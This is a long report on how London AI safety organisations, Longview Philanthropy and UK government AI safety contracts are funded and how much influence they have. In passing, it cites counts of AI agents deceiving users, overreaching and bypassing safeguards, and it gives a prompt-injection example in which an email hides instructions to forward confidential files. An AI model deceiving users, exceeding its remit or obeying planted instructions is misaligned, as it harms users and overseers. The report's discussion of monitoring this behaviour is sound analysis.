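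The Observatory's later figures do not show a steady rise since the spring. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year so far, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The Centre had already counted 319 in the 32 days to 12 March, so June was probably well below that level and July may only have returned to it. News reports called July a record, and it could be the highest calendar month, because the earlier period included parts of both February and March.

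Other counts are much lower because they use different sources and rules. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which draws heavily on news stories, added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. None of these figures measures how often AI systems misbehave, because many users never post about what happened to them and company programmers often can't share their work.

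The Centre compares its method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report suspected side effects of medicines. A regulator can use a rise in reports about one drug to decide what to investigate, even though some reports are mistaken and most patients never file one. AISI could use the Observatory's data in the same way, to choose which AI behaviour to test next. But the data fall well short of what the Centre proposed in 2024, because officials would still learn about failures from whatever users chose to post on X.

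### Influence and access

An organisation that advises in private has trouble proving that it changed anything. Officials may already have favoured an idea that the government adopts, and an adviser whose idea is rejected may still have talked ministers out of something worse, with no new policy to show for it. The officials who know what happened usually cannot discuss it, and the adviser needs to stay on good terms with them.

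The incident work is among the Centre's better evidence of influence on government, since AISI would probably not have paid for the study if it had no interest in the results. But the funding shows only that part of the government wanted the information. The Centre's main request, a national reporting system, still seems to be unmet.

Some critics think such groups already have too much access. Before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, they complained that people linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, had gained too much influence over British AI policy. They feared that ministers would worry about extinction and neglect problems such as discrimination. The complaint about networks has some basis. Jade Leung, who co-wrote *Future Proof*, later became AISI's chief technology officer. She was well qualified, but the pool of people moving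 between these jobs is small. The complaint about neglect applies less to the Centre's reporting proposal, which covered bias and benefit payments stopped by mistake.

The usual reply is that industry has far more access to government. The gap in ministerial meetings between AI companies and ControlAI strongly supports this for ministers, but the Centre often works with civil servants, and departments do not publish most meetings with them. Companies also meet civil servants, so the true gap in access could be larger or smaller.

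The Centre could make its influence easier to judge by publishing its private advice after the government makes a decision. Readers could then compare the advice with the policy. Officials might be less frank with the Centre as a result, but waiting a year or two to publish would reduce that problem.

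## Longview Philanthropy

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on what to fund, mainly in AI safety and nuclear weapons policy, and gives most of this advice in private. It also runs funds that donors can give to, and chooses the grants itself.

Longview Philanthropy's founder, Natalie Cargill, was a London barrister who had also worked with the United Nations Human Rights Council (Longview Philanthropy, *Natalie Cargill*). Longview was probably first called Effective Giving UK, because Prism the Gift Fund (2019) billed Cargill as the founder of an organisation with that name at a debate in April 2019. Cargill was also once president, a title Katie Hearsum now holds. Simran Dhaliwal, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, is chief executive.

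Longview Philanthropy started in London but now has an American parent. Longview's *Organizational Structure* describes the parent as a 501(c)(3) charity and its subsidiary as a British company limited by guarantee. The parent has been tax-exempt since February 2024, according to the charity profile *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc*.

### Finding and advising donors

Longview relies heavily on introductions to donors. In *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors* (2025), it asks readers who know a potential donor to get in touch. It also hosts dinners and talks, including one for finance professionals in December 2024 and one for employees of a technology company in February 2025.

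Longview's services depend on how much a donor gives. People who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, and already accept the case for it, get a call with senior staff and a choice of Longview's best current recommendations. Longview concentrates on people who give more than $1 million a year and might give much more. It teaches them about AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, introduces them to experts and other donors, and handles the paperwork. According to the EA Forum, this service is free and includes residential summits.

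Teaching donors gives Longview more influence than recommending grants does. A donor who is unsure whether to fund AI safety or cancer research will learn about AI risk from an organisation that already has AI grants to suggest. They may still choose cancer research, but would need to look elsewhere for an equally good case for it.

### How Longview chooses a grant

Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* sets out the process:

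1. Staff look for large, neglected problems on which more money could bring quick progress.
2. They make a longlist of projects from their own research and from outside experts, then pick the most promising.
3. For each project, they ask what the grant would achieve, why it might fail, how competent the key people are, and what would happen without Longview's money.
4. They resolve the remaining questions, settle the budget and write down predictions.
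5. If at least two staff members think the opportunity is exceptional, Longview recommends it.
6. The donor receives a report with the case for the grant, the best case against it, and the predictions.
7. Once the donor approves, Longview checks the recipient's governance and registration, helps transfer the money and follows up.

The rule in step 5 was less of a safeguard when the AI team was small. In April 2025 the team had only two people, so either both had to agree or one had to persuade a colleague from another team.

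Longview accepts that many grants will fail, as venture capitalists do with investments. If nine grants of $500,000 achieve nothing and the tenth prevents $50 million of damage, the total of $5 million was well spent. But after nine failures, a donor can't easily tell whether Longview has been unlucky or has poor judgement.

Townsend (2023) wrote *Evaluation report* for Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages effective giving, to check how Longview's process worked in practice. He saw private documents on several grants but had to keep the recipients anonymous. In one case, another funder had referred the project to Longview. Longview consulted two well-qualified independent advisers and the previous funder, and made part of the grant depend on the project's first-year performance. Townsend found no serious gap in the reasoning, though he lacked the technical knowledge to check most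 of its premises.

The other case was several years old, so he could compare Longview's forecasts with what had happened. The recipient had done at least as well as Longview predicted. But in its follow-up documents, Longview had not fully checked the forecasts, and its account of the people involved contained no negative points.

Other investigations were less thorough. At least one hardly discussed how large the grant should be. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant, which could make its judgement look better than it was. If six of ten grants met their targets, and Longview renewed those six and one of the others, it would find a success rate of 86% (six of seven) instead of the true 60%.

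Townsend's overall verdict was very favourable, but Giving What We Can was not neutral, because it had started the fund he was evaluating, asked Longview to choose the grants and written the fund's public reports. Townsend disclosed this and said his team had only about ten researcher-days for each organisation it reviewed.

### Pooled funds

Donors who want to choose individual grants can take Longview's advice and pay the recipients directly. Donors to a pooled fund let Longview choose, which is faster because Longview can respond to an urgent request within days without asking each donor.

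| | Individual advice on AI | Frontier AI Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People giving over $100,000 a year | People giving over $100,000 | Anyone, until September 2026 |
| Who chooses the grants | The donor | Longview | Longview |
| Who receives the grant reports | The donor | Donors and potential donors | The public |

The Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. The much smaller Emerging Challenges Fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each.

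The public fund also had less freedom, because it favoured projects that ordinary donors could easily understand. In a November 2025 post, Longview Philanthropy explained that it does not publish reports on its private funds so that those funds can support riskier or confidential work. This is a reasonable argument for projects such as private talks between Chinese and American experts, which publicity might ruin. It is weaker for ordinary research grants, whose recipients will probably want to publish anyway.

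### How much money it moves, and who pays its costs

Longview directed about $100 million from 2018 to 2024 and advised on more than $70 million in 2025, according to its 2026 job advertisement for a *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*. It aimed to move about $200 million in 2026 and expected this to make it the second-largest funder of AI safety. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), expected its AI and biosecurity teams to give around $1 billion that year.

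The share for AI is less certain. In an earlier advertisement, *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)*, Longview Philanthropy expected to direct "tens of millions of dollars" to reducing AI risks in 2025. That implies at least $20 million, or a little under 30% of a $70 million total, but the share could be much higher.

Charity accounts are little help in checking these totals because many donors pay recipients directly. According to Impala's AI-written profile, Longview's American charity made only $455,100 in grants in 2024.

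Even an accurate total of the donations made on Longview's advice would not measure its effect. If a donor gives $10 million on its advice but would have given $7 million to similar projects anyway, Longview has added $3 million, plus any benefit from a better choice of projects.

Open Philanthropy has paid much of Longview's own running costs. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* records four grants worth about $4 million for this purpose. A much larger grant followed in October 2024. *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* (2024) puts it at $15.2 million, while Open Philanthropy's list of grants shows $16 million.

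Because donors pay no fee, Longview earns no commission for steering them towards a particular charity. But it depends on Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder in the field, and so could find it harder to tell a donor that Open Philanthropy has backed the wrong projects.

### London and American recipients

In 2024 the Emerging Challenges Fund gave $150,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Longview Philanthropy summarised the purpose as "Advising on biosecurity & AI policy". The grant seems to have supported the Centre's general work rather than a specific project.

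The effect of Longview's grant is hard to judge. AISI, not Longview, paid for the Centre's study of scheming incidents, and the Centre's main request, national incident reporting, still seems unmet. The grant may have helped the Centre keep advising officials between projects, which would be valuable but almost impossible for an outsider to verify.

The fund's other grants that year went elsewhere.

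| Recipient | Base | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six civil society organisations | European Union | $733,000 | Emergency support for work on the EU's AI Act |
| Council on Strategic Risks | United States | $210,000 | Promoting non-nuclear deterrence |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | London | $150,000 | Policy advice on AI and biosecurity |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | United States | $150,000 | Placing technical experts in government |
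| Pacific Forum | United States | $50,000 | Unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese |

London organisations received about 12% of the fund's money and American organisations 32%, so the fund shows no sign of favouring its home city. In 2025 its policy grants focused on the United States and Europe.

But the fund's $1.5 million in 2025 was only about 2% of the money Longview advised on, and the private grants could follow a different pattern. If anything, the available evidence suggests a preference for America. Longview named American policy advocacy as an underfunded priority in 2025, and in June 2026 it advertised for up to three more people to work on it (*US AI Policy Grantmaker*).

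### Criticisms

A few people at Longview can decide which new AI safety groups survive. Longview says it has enough money "to seed and sustain major organisations" and that this gives it a significant role in shaping the field. It now recruits founders and starts areas of research, as well as choosing among existing projects. A researcher whose ideas don't appeal to its staff could therefore lose one of the few funders able to pay for a new organisation.

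Longview has since hired more people to make these decisions. It now lists ten people in its AI programme, including a chief of staff, and consults outside experts. This makes it less likely that one person's mistake will keep a good project from being funded, though the benefit is smaller if the staff and experts share the same assumptions.

Critics also object that the large funders are too close to one another. Townsend found that the Emerging Challenges Fund was more likely than a comparable fund to pay for projects that Open Philanthropy or Longview's own donors would otherwise have supported. In such cases, an extra donation may only free up another funder's money. Longview says in *Head of Development Operations* that it supports work other funders "can't or won't adequately cover". Some projects, for example, need donors from a particular country or want to depend less on one large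 funder. These needs are a good reason to have a second adviser, even one with similar views, but such an adviser does little for projects that both funders dislike.

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes a much stronger accusation, alleging a premeditated campaign to build support for slowing AI development. It cites Page Hedley, who was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025 and later helped lead a nonprofit that supported an open letter calling for a slowdown. Hedley's former job is poor evidence that Longview planned the letter, though it does show how small the field is. The student newspaper also reports that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy* gives a total of $15 million by July 2022, four months before FTX collapsed.

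Longview's Digital Sentience Fund pays for work on whether AI systems could have experiences and how people should treat them if they do. A commenter on Longview's November 2025 post endorsed its Frontier AI Fund but not this one. They worried that it would recruit people to study the welfare of present-day AI, when they thought the important question was what kinds of artificial minds might fill the distant future. The fund's manager shared the long-term aim but thought that broad research and a larger field were among the best ways to pursue it.

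They could argue about this because Longview had announced the fund publicly. Outsiders usually can't argue about an individual grant from a private fund. The donors receive Longview's best case against each recommendation, but an outside expert who could spot a mistake in that case will probably never see it.

### New money from AI

Anthropic's stock market debut in late 2026 made the choice of adviser far more important. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many of its 5,300 employees will also become rich, although many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare nonprofit, thought knowing philanthropic advisers might matter more to charities than knowing the employees.

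Longview had already begun to focus on larger donors. In 2026 it closed the Emerging Challenges Fund, which had granted more than $3.5 million in four years. Longview says in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that a public fund takes sustained attention and that it is better placed to advise major donors. The closure makes financial sense, since one large donor can give more in a day than the fund's 2,171 donors gave in a year. It also ends the public grant reports that let outsiders see some of Longview's choices in AI.

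Anthropic's employees could greatly increase how much money Longview moves. If 100 of them each gave $1 million a year on Longview's advice, their gifts would equal half its 2026 target.

Those employees could have a conflict of interest. For example, one might give $1 million to the Frontier AI Fund and keep $5 million in Anthropic shares. A grant to a group campaigning for strict limits on AI training might reduce the value of those shares. Longview chooses the fund's grants at its own discretion, so the employee could not veto this one. But they could stop giving the following year, and Longview's staff would know that.

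## The British government as client and partner

A government department can drop an organisation as easily as a donor who dislikes Longview's choices can stop giving. How much that matters depends on what the organisation gets from the government. Under a contract, the government pays for work it has chosen. Under a grant, it pays towards research that the recipient proposed. In an unpaid partnership, the two share information or staff. An organisation can also give advice without any agreement, though ministers can ignore it.

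Officials use the word "partner" loosely, so an announcement of a partnership doesn't show whether anyone is being paid.

### The Taskforce's outside partners

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023, its parent department, DSIT, employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that a growing team had more than 50 years' combined experience. The report described such researchers as some of the hardest people in the world to hire, and the Taskforce needed results before the Bletchley Park summit in November, so it also looked for outside help.

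None of its first partners was a London organisation. ARC Evals, now called METR, had tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to help design tests of AI's effects on society.

Hogarth writes in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that by the second progress report the Taskforce had 11 partners, working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour. The list published by OpenMined, a nonprofit that joined at the same time, includes three from London: Faculty, Advai and Apollo Research. Computer Weekly reported that Apollo would help the Taskforce understand how people might lose control of AI systems. Advai's task was presumably to find inputs that make AI systems fail, which was its speciality.

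Faculty had a £487,325 government contract for "AI Safety Research Services" from 5 September to 3 November 2023, according to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's online register. The contract ended the day after the AI Safety Summit, so the Frontier AI Taskforce probably wanted the work for the summit.

Apollo Research also advises governments in public. Its paper *The Loss of Control Playbook* divides loss of control into three degrees (deviation, bounded and strict) and proposes precautions that governments could take now.

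### Who got paid

The table lists known government work by London organisations. It is incomplete, and some of the contracts are unrelated to severe risks.

| Supplier | Buyer | Value | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | DSIT, for the Taskforce | £487,325 | September–November 2023 | AI safety research |
| Apollo Research | The Taskforce | Payment unclear | From October 2023 | Expertise on loss of control |
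| Faculty | DSIT, for AISI | £1,054,475 | January–April 2024 | Research on misuse and safeguards |
| Smarter Society | DSIT, for AISI | £2,300,000 | October 2024–March 2025 | Running a fund for outside evaluations |
| Faculty | DSIT, for AISI | £298,630 | November 2024–March 2025 | Mapping attacks on AI systems and the defences against them |
| Faculty | Environment department | £1,500,000 | August 2025–August 2027 | Trial AI tools for the "reset" of relations with the EU |
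| Faculty | Home Office | £600,000 | September 2025–August 2027 | AI infrastructure |
| Advai and four other firms | Defence AI Centre | £17,500,000 in total | Awarded December 2025 | Technical support |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | AISI | Unclear | From February 2026 | Loss of Control Observatory |

Faculty's three safety contracts totalled £1.84 million. Contracts Finder (2024) lists four topics for the largest: spear-phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim), a "jailbreaking pipeline" (presumably an organised process for bypassing models' safeguards), models that handle more than text, and "bio data obfuscation" (which may mean disguising dangerous biological information).

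DSIT awarded Faculty's first two contracts without competition. It justified the 2023 award on Find a Tender, the register for larger contracts, by citing "a unique capability Faculty have", but didn't explain what that capability was. Given the earlier suspicion about Faculty's pandemic contracts, a fuller explanation would have helped.

Besides Faculty, two American firms benefited from this. Gryphon Scientific won £267,618 in January 2024 because DSIT said nobody else could supply the service, according to Find Tender's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024). Pattern Labs also received a direct award that month (Contracts Finder, 2024). AISI seems to have been buying in a hurry from any firm it thought could do the work.

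Smarter Society's £2.3 million probably included money to pass on to evaluators, so not all of it was the firm's fee. DSIT published the Contracts Finder (2025) notice six months after the contract ended. Advai's share of the defence work is also unknown, because Find a Tender gives only the total for all five suppliers. An equal split would give Advai £3.5 million, but the suppliers include the much larger Capgemini and Deloitte.

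The evidence that AISI paid for the Centre's Observatory is weaker than that for the other payments. 0dev's *UK report reveals sharp rise in AI loss of control incidents*, a post on a small website, says AISI funded the Observatory. A contract notice or an entry in DSIT's published spending data would be better evidence and show the amount.

A government contract for Apollo would be easy to miss because it might well be in the name of Rethink Priorities, the fiscal sponsor that handled Apollo's money until January 2026. In July 2025 DSIT awarded Rethink Priorities UK, apparently the sponsor's British arm, a contract worth up to £5 million to research and test models' cyber and autonomous abilities. Apollo or another sponsored project could have done some of this work, but Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) names only Rethink Priorities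 UK.

That contract attracted 18 bids. DSIT gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%, so an expert team could beat a much cheaper one. Rethink Priorities UK is based in Eastbourne, on the south coast. Its contract was worth more than all the AISI contracts in the table combined, so AISI does not appear to favour London suppliers.

### One contract from tender to delivery

Faculty's £298,630 contract shows how AISI buys research when it holds a competition. AISI wanted threat models, which describe how an attacker might get past an AI system's defences. Contracts Finder (2024) and the order form, AI Safety Institute's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), give the main steps:

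1. AISI used a government purchasing system for AI services, which suppliers join before they bid for particular jobs. The notice put the value between £298,000 and £900,000.
2. Bidding closed at noon on 16 September 2024.
3. AISI chose Faculty on 16 October.
4. The order form, dated 21 October, named two subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa, and allowed no expenses on top of the price.
5. Faculty began on 11 November and had until 31 March 2025 to finish.

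Faculty had to map the "attack surfaces, attack vectors, and system safeguards" of several commercial AI systems. If an assistant reads a company's emails, for example, the inbox is part of its attack surface because outsiders can put text there. An attack vector might be an email with hidden instructions to forward confidential files. One safeguard might be a filter that scans incoming mail, and a good threat model would record whether the filter can detect the hidden text.

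According to BidStats' *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), the work was also meant to improve AISI's classification of attacks and safeguards. The order form leaves the exact deliverables and the timing of progress reports to a separate specification. The intended reader was AISI's own safeguards team, and a public catalogue of weaknesses in commercial systems would have helped attackers. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the work was worth the money.

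Work began eight weeks after the deadline for bids and lasted only 20 weeks. A developer can release a new model in eight weeks. A direct award avoids most of that delay, which is the best argument for the contracts awarded without competition in 2023 and early 2024.

Faculty had also red-teamed models for OpenAI, and that experience would have been useful to AISI. The notice doesn't name the systems Faculty mapped, but if they included OpenAI's, Faculty was judging one client's defences for another.

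### Research grants

AISI has run three main grant programmes, on quite different terms.

| Programme | Size of each award | Who could apply | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £200,000 | Universities, businesses and nonprofits | Projects of about a year |
| Challenge Fund | £50,000–£200,000 | Universities and nonprofits | Payment in monthly arrears, after progress reports |
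| Alignment Project | £50,000–£1 million | Researchers from any discipline | Computing credits, help from AISI's researchers and possible private investment |

The first programme received more than 300 applications and funded 20 of them. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists winners at Imperial College, King's College London and Queen Mary, but none of the London companies or nonprofits described so far. Most of the money went to universities, for work on subjects such as AI in telecoms networks and the training of workers.

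The Challenge Fund's payment terms are harder on a small nonprofit than on a university. The nonprofit has to pay its staff, report its progress and then wait for the money, so it needs a few months' costs in reserve. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* says AISI may pay one instalment in advance in exceptional cases. Companies such as Advai and Mindgard can't apply as lead organisations, and Apollo probably lost its eligibility to do so when it became a for-profit company.

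The Alignment Project is much larger. More than 800 people or teams from 466 institutions in 42 countries applied to its first round. AISI shortlisted 101 and chose 60. With £27 million available, the average award would be about £450,000. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three winners in detail: a Canadian nonprofit and two groups led from American universities. Any London winners would appear in AISI's full list of awardees.

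The Alignment Project's first £15 million was a substantial addition to the field. By comparison, Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical work on alignment and oversight in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

Some of this money is private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the project. This could be awkward for an evaluator like Apollo, whose rules forbid separate grants from organisations it tests. If each grant drew on all contributions in proportion to their size, a £500,000 award would include about £104,000 from OpenAI.

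Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals in AISI's selection process. This limits the influence the money can buy and would make it hard for OpenAI to use it to reward a friendly researcher. But Apollo's rule is about where money comes from, so Apollo would need to decide whether passing it through a government fund makes enough difference.

The programme is also an unreliable source of income. When AISI announced the winners in February 2026, it said another round would open that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

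### What each side gains

The government gets specialists it would otherwise need months to recruit, and can stop paying them when it no longer needs them. It also gets a range of expertise that few employers have. A department that wants to know about pathogens this month and spear-phishing next month would struggle to justify permanent staff for both.

AISI has tried to create more suppliers as well as hire existing ones. It paid the consultancy Capgemini £1.875 million in the winter of 2024–25 to help "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", according to Contracts Finder (2025). Smarter Society's fund had a similar purpose, since AISI wanted to "massively increase" its stock of evaluations. A small London firm could benefit from either without its own contract.

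Government work gives the firms income and, potentially, access to AI models. Developers promised the Taskforce deep access to their models in 2023, while DSIT has found that private assurance firms struggle to get any. A firm working for AISI might therefore test a system it could not otherwise examine, but only if AISI is free to share its access.

Working for the government can also help a firm win more government work. An official who needs to hire an AI tester quickly can defend choosing one that AISI has already used. Advai joined the Taskforce's work and two years later won its place on the Defence AI Centre's contract, which attracted 49 bids, though this doesn't show that the earlier work helped.

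### The costs of a dominant buyer

AISI is a big customer by the standards of government AI testing. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press (2026). AISI therefore has about $80 million a year, even though the British economy is around one-eighth the size of the American one. A London firm that loses AISI's business can't easily replace it with similar work for the American government.

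The contracts are also short. Faculty's three lasted about two, three and five months. The last of them ended on 31 March 2025, the end of the government's financial year, as did Smarter Society's and Capgemini's. When a contract ends, a firm of 400 people can move its researchers to other projects, but a start-up of ten may have to lay them off.

Faculty depends more on the government as a whole than on AISI. BidSonar's *Faculty Science Limited* (2026) counts 55 public contracts since 2018, nine of them still running in November 2026. Faculty's sale to Accenture has made any single contract less important.

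The Taskforce also recruited people who had worked for its partners. By September 2023 its team included former staff of Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, both of which it was also announcing as partners. There is less evidence that the government recruited from London groups in this way. Jade Leung of AISI had co-written *Future Proof* for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, but that does not show she had been on its staff.

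AISI needs less outside help as it hires. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and has since recruited over 100 technical staff. It also released its testing platform, Inspect, and later dozens of evaluations, all free for anyone to use. These free tools save small evaluators months of work but make it harder for them to sell similar tools.

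Faculty's contracts fit this pattern. Their monthly value was roughly £240,000 in 2023, £350,000 in early 2024 and £65,000 the following winter. The last job was narrower, though, and AISI still buys research even though it now does much more itself. It signed the £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK only months after that job. It has also sought outside help with monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure, and Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* lists RAND Europe as the supplier at £348,959.

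### Does government money discourage criticism?

Faculty has a reason not to criticise ministers, since many government departments are its customers. ControlAI campaigns openly for a superintelligence ban that the government has refused. But Faculty sells software and ControlAI exists to change policy, so they would probably behave differently even if neither had ever received public money. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that government money stops Faculty from criticising ministers.

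A better comparison would be between one organisation's statements before and after it was paid. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned that ministers might learn about new AI dangers from the news. In August 2026, when AISI was reportedly funding its Observatory, it called on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. The Centre may have become more careful about criticising its funder, or it may have addressed companies just because they hold the data. Two statements are far too few to tell, and the comparison leaves out any criticism the Centre made in private.

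In autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary energy and data centres and its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

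Someone could collect a dozen such claims and compare how often paid and unpaid groups working on the same subject challenged them in public. But London has so few of these organisations that one outspoken director could change the result. There is not yet enough evidence to say whether paid partners criticise the government less.

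## How the organisations are funded and staffed

Only some of the London organisations receive government contracts or grants. The rest of the money comes from philanthropists, investors and private customers. The table also includes the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research group that moved from Oxford to London in April 2025. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Organisation | Latest figure for money | Main sources | Largest source | Staff |
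|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | $4.6 million in known grants since 2023; 2026 seed round of unknown size | Grants, fees and, since 2026, investors | Open Philanthropy, 81% of known grants | 8 researchers and engineers (2023) |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $565,000 from Jaan Tallinn (2025) | Grants | — | — |
| Conjecture | About $10 million raised (2022, Omega's estimate) | Investors | — | At least 22 (2023) |
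| ControlAI | — | — | — | 9 to 15 (2024–26) |
| Faculty | — | Business and government clients | — | About 400 (January 2026) |
| GovAI | $11.9 million spent (2025) | Grants | — | 40 (end of 2025) |
| London Initiative for Safe AI | $1.65 million grant (2025) | Grants | Open Philanthropy, all known grants | — |
| Longview Philanthropy | Grant of $15–16 million for running costs (2024) | Grants | — | 13 on AI (mid-2026) |
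| Mindgard | About $42 million raised (by 2026) | Investors | — | 15 (before its latest round) |

The money column mixes a year's spending, single grants and total investment, so readers can't use it to rank the organisations by size. Accounts at Companies House should fill some of the gaps in the staff column but may not show ControlAI's income. ControlAI's American 501(c)(4) has to report its income each year but doesn't have to name its donors publicly.

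### What each kind of money is good for

Grants suit new organisations that have nothing to sell. According to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023), Apollo received $1,535,480 in June 2023, a month after it publicly introduced itself. Most of the grants to London organisations are for "general support", so the recipient can change its research plan without asking the donor. But the donor can decline to renew, and few other donors could replace a grant as large as Apollo's.

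Some grants also depend on the recipient raising money from other donors. In 2025 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, offered GovAI $756,000, of which $696,000 was a matching pledge. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives examples of matching rates from $0.50 to $3 for each dollar raised. To collect the full pledge, GovAI would have to raise another $696,000 at the $1 rate, but only $232,000 at the $3 rate. Matching encourages recipients to find more donors, but their staff have to spend time looking for them.

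Investors can provide much more at once than grantmakers. Mindgard's latest round brought in $30 million, nearly as much as the $34.3 million that Tallinn's fund recommended for about 90 grants in 2025. But investors want a product that can grow, so Mindgard could raise this money more easily for red-teaming software than for a study of whether future models will scheme.

Running a company also creates work that a small research group can mostly avoid. In late 2025 Apollo Research advertised for its first full-time lawyer. According to the job advert, *Legal & Compliance Manager*, the lawyer would negotiate contracts with frontier developers and large businesses, protect Apollo's intellectual property and handle office leases in Britain, the United States and Switzerland.

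Short contracts suit a firm with many clients, such as Faculty, better than a group with one long research project.

Small donors are the least likely funders to all stop giving at the same time. GovAI accepts gifts through Giving What We Can and Every.org, but it could hardly fund itself that way. The average gift to Longview's public fund in 2025 was $690. At that size, GovAI would have needed more than 17,000 gifts to cover its costs that year.

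### How long a grant lasts

A London group of 15 people would spend $3 million a year if each person cost $200,000, including office space and computing. That cost per person is the middle of the range Apollo gave for a researcher in 2023, and GovAI's was roughly similar in 2025. GovAI spent $11.9 million, or about $215,000 per person-year, including the one-off cost of fitting out a new office. This counts its 30 to 40 staff and its three-month fellows, whose work was equivalent to that of about 20 more full-time staff.

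The group's costs are then $3 million a year, or $250,000 a month. On 1 January it receives $2,178,700, the size of Open Philanthropy's second grant to Apollo, and it has no other income.

| Situation | Calculation | When |
|---|---|---|
| Three months of money left | ($2,178,700 − $750,000) ÷ $250,000 = 5.7 months | About 21 June |
| No money left | $2,178,700 ÷ $250,000 = 8.7 months | About 21 September |
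| No money left, after growing to 20 people at the start | $2,178,700 ÷ $333,333 = 6.5 months | Mid-July |

A careful director would want the next grant by 21 June, and would have to apply long before then. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs Tallinn's grant rounds. In 2026 it closed applications between April and July and planned to announce its recommendations between September and November, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the field's funders. If the group applied in April and heard back in November, it would have run out of money about two months before the answer came.

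The fund can pay some applicants before a round ends through "speculation grants". In 2025 it gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience $40,000 this way, enough to run the imaginary group for about five days. A newer programme, Lightcone Commons, planned to answer its first applicants within two months and to hold four rounds a year. This schedule would help small groups, though the programme expected to give only $20 million in 2026.

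Exchange rates add a smaller risk. The group pays its staff in pounds, so if the pound rose by 10% against the dollar, a dollar grant would run out more than three weeks sooner. Open Philanthropy made several of its grants to the London Initiative for Safe AI in pounds, which removed this risk for the recipient.

### How much comes from American donors

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the American couple Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, or around 72% of the $554 million total for the funders it lists. Many of the digest's figures are its author's best guesses, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another.

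A similar calculation is possible for three London nonprofits, using grants that donors have published since 2023. One of these nonprofits, Apollo, is now a company.

| Donor | Apollo Research | London Initiative for Safe AI | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $3.71 million | $3.44 million | — | 69% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $0.88 million | — | $1.37 million | 22% |
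| Future of Life Institute | — | — | $0.77 million | 7% |
| Longview's public fund | — | — | $0.15 million | 1% |
| Total | $4.60 million | $3.44 million | $2.29 million | |

Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, gave 77% of this money. Not all of the money is American, since Tallinn is Estonian, but almost none of it can be traced to British donors. The amounts for 2023 come from Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which lists the grants Tallinn made to Apollo through three channels.

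The true American share could be higher or lower, because the calculation leaves out Tallinn's 2024 round, government money, fees and private gifts. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn publish most of their grants, but rich Londoners who give on Longview's advice may not appear in any public list, so the table probably overstates how much these organisations depend on the two donors.

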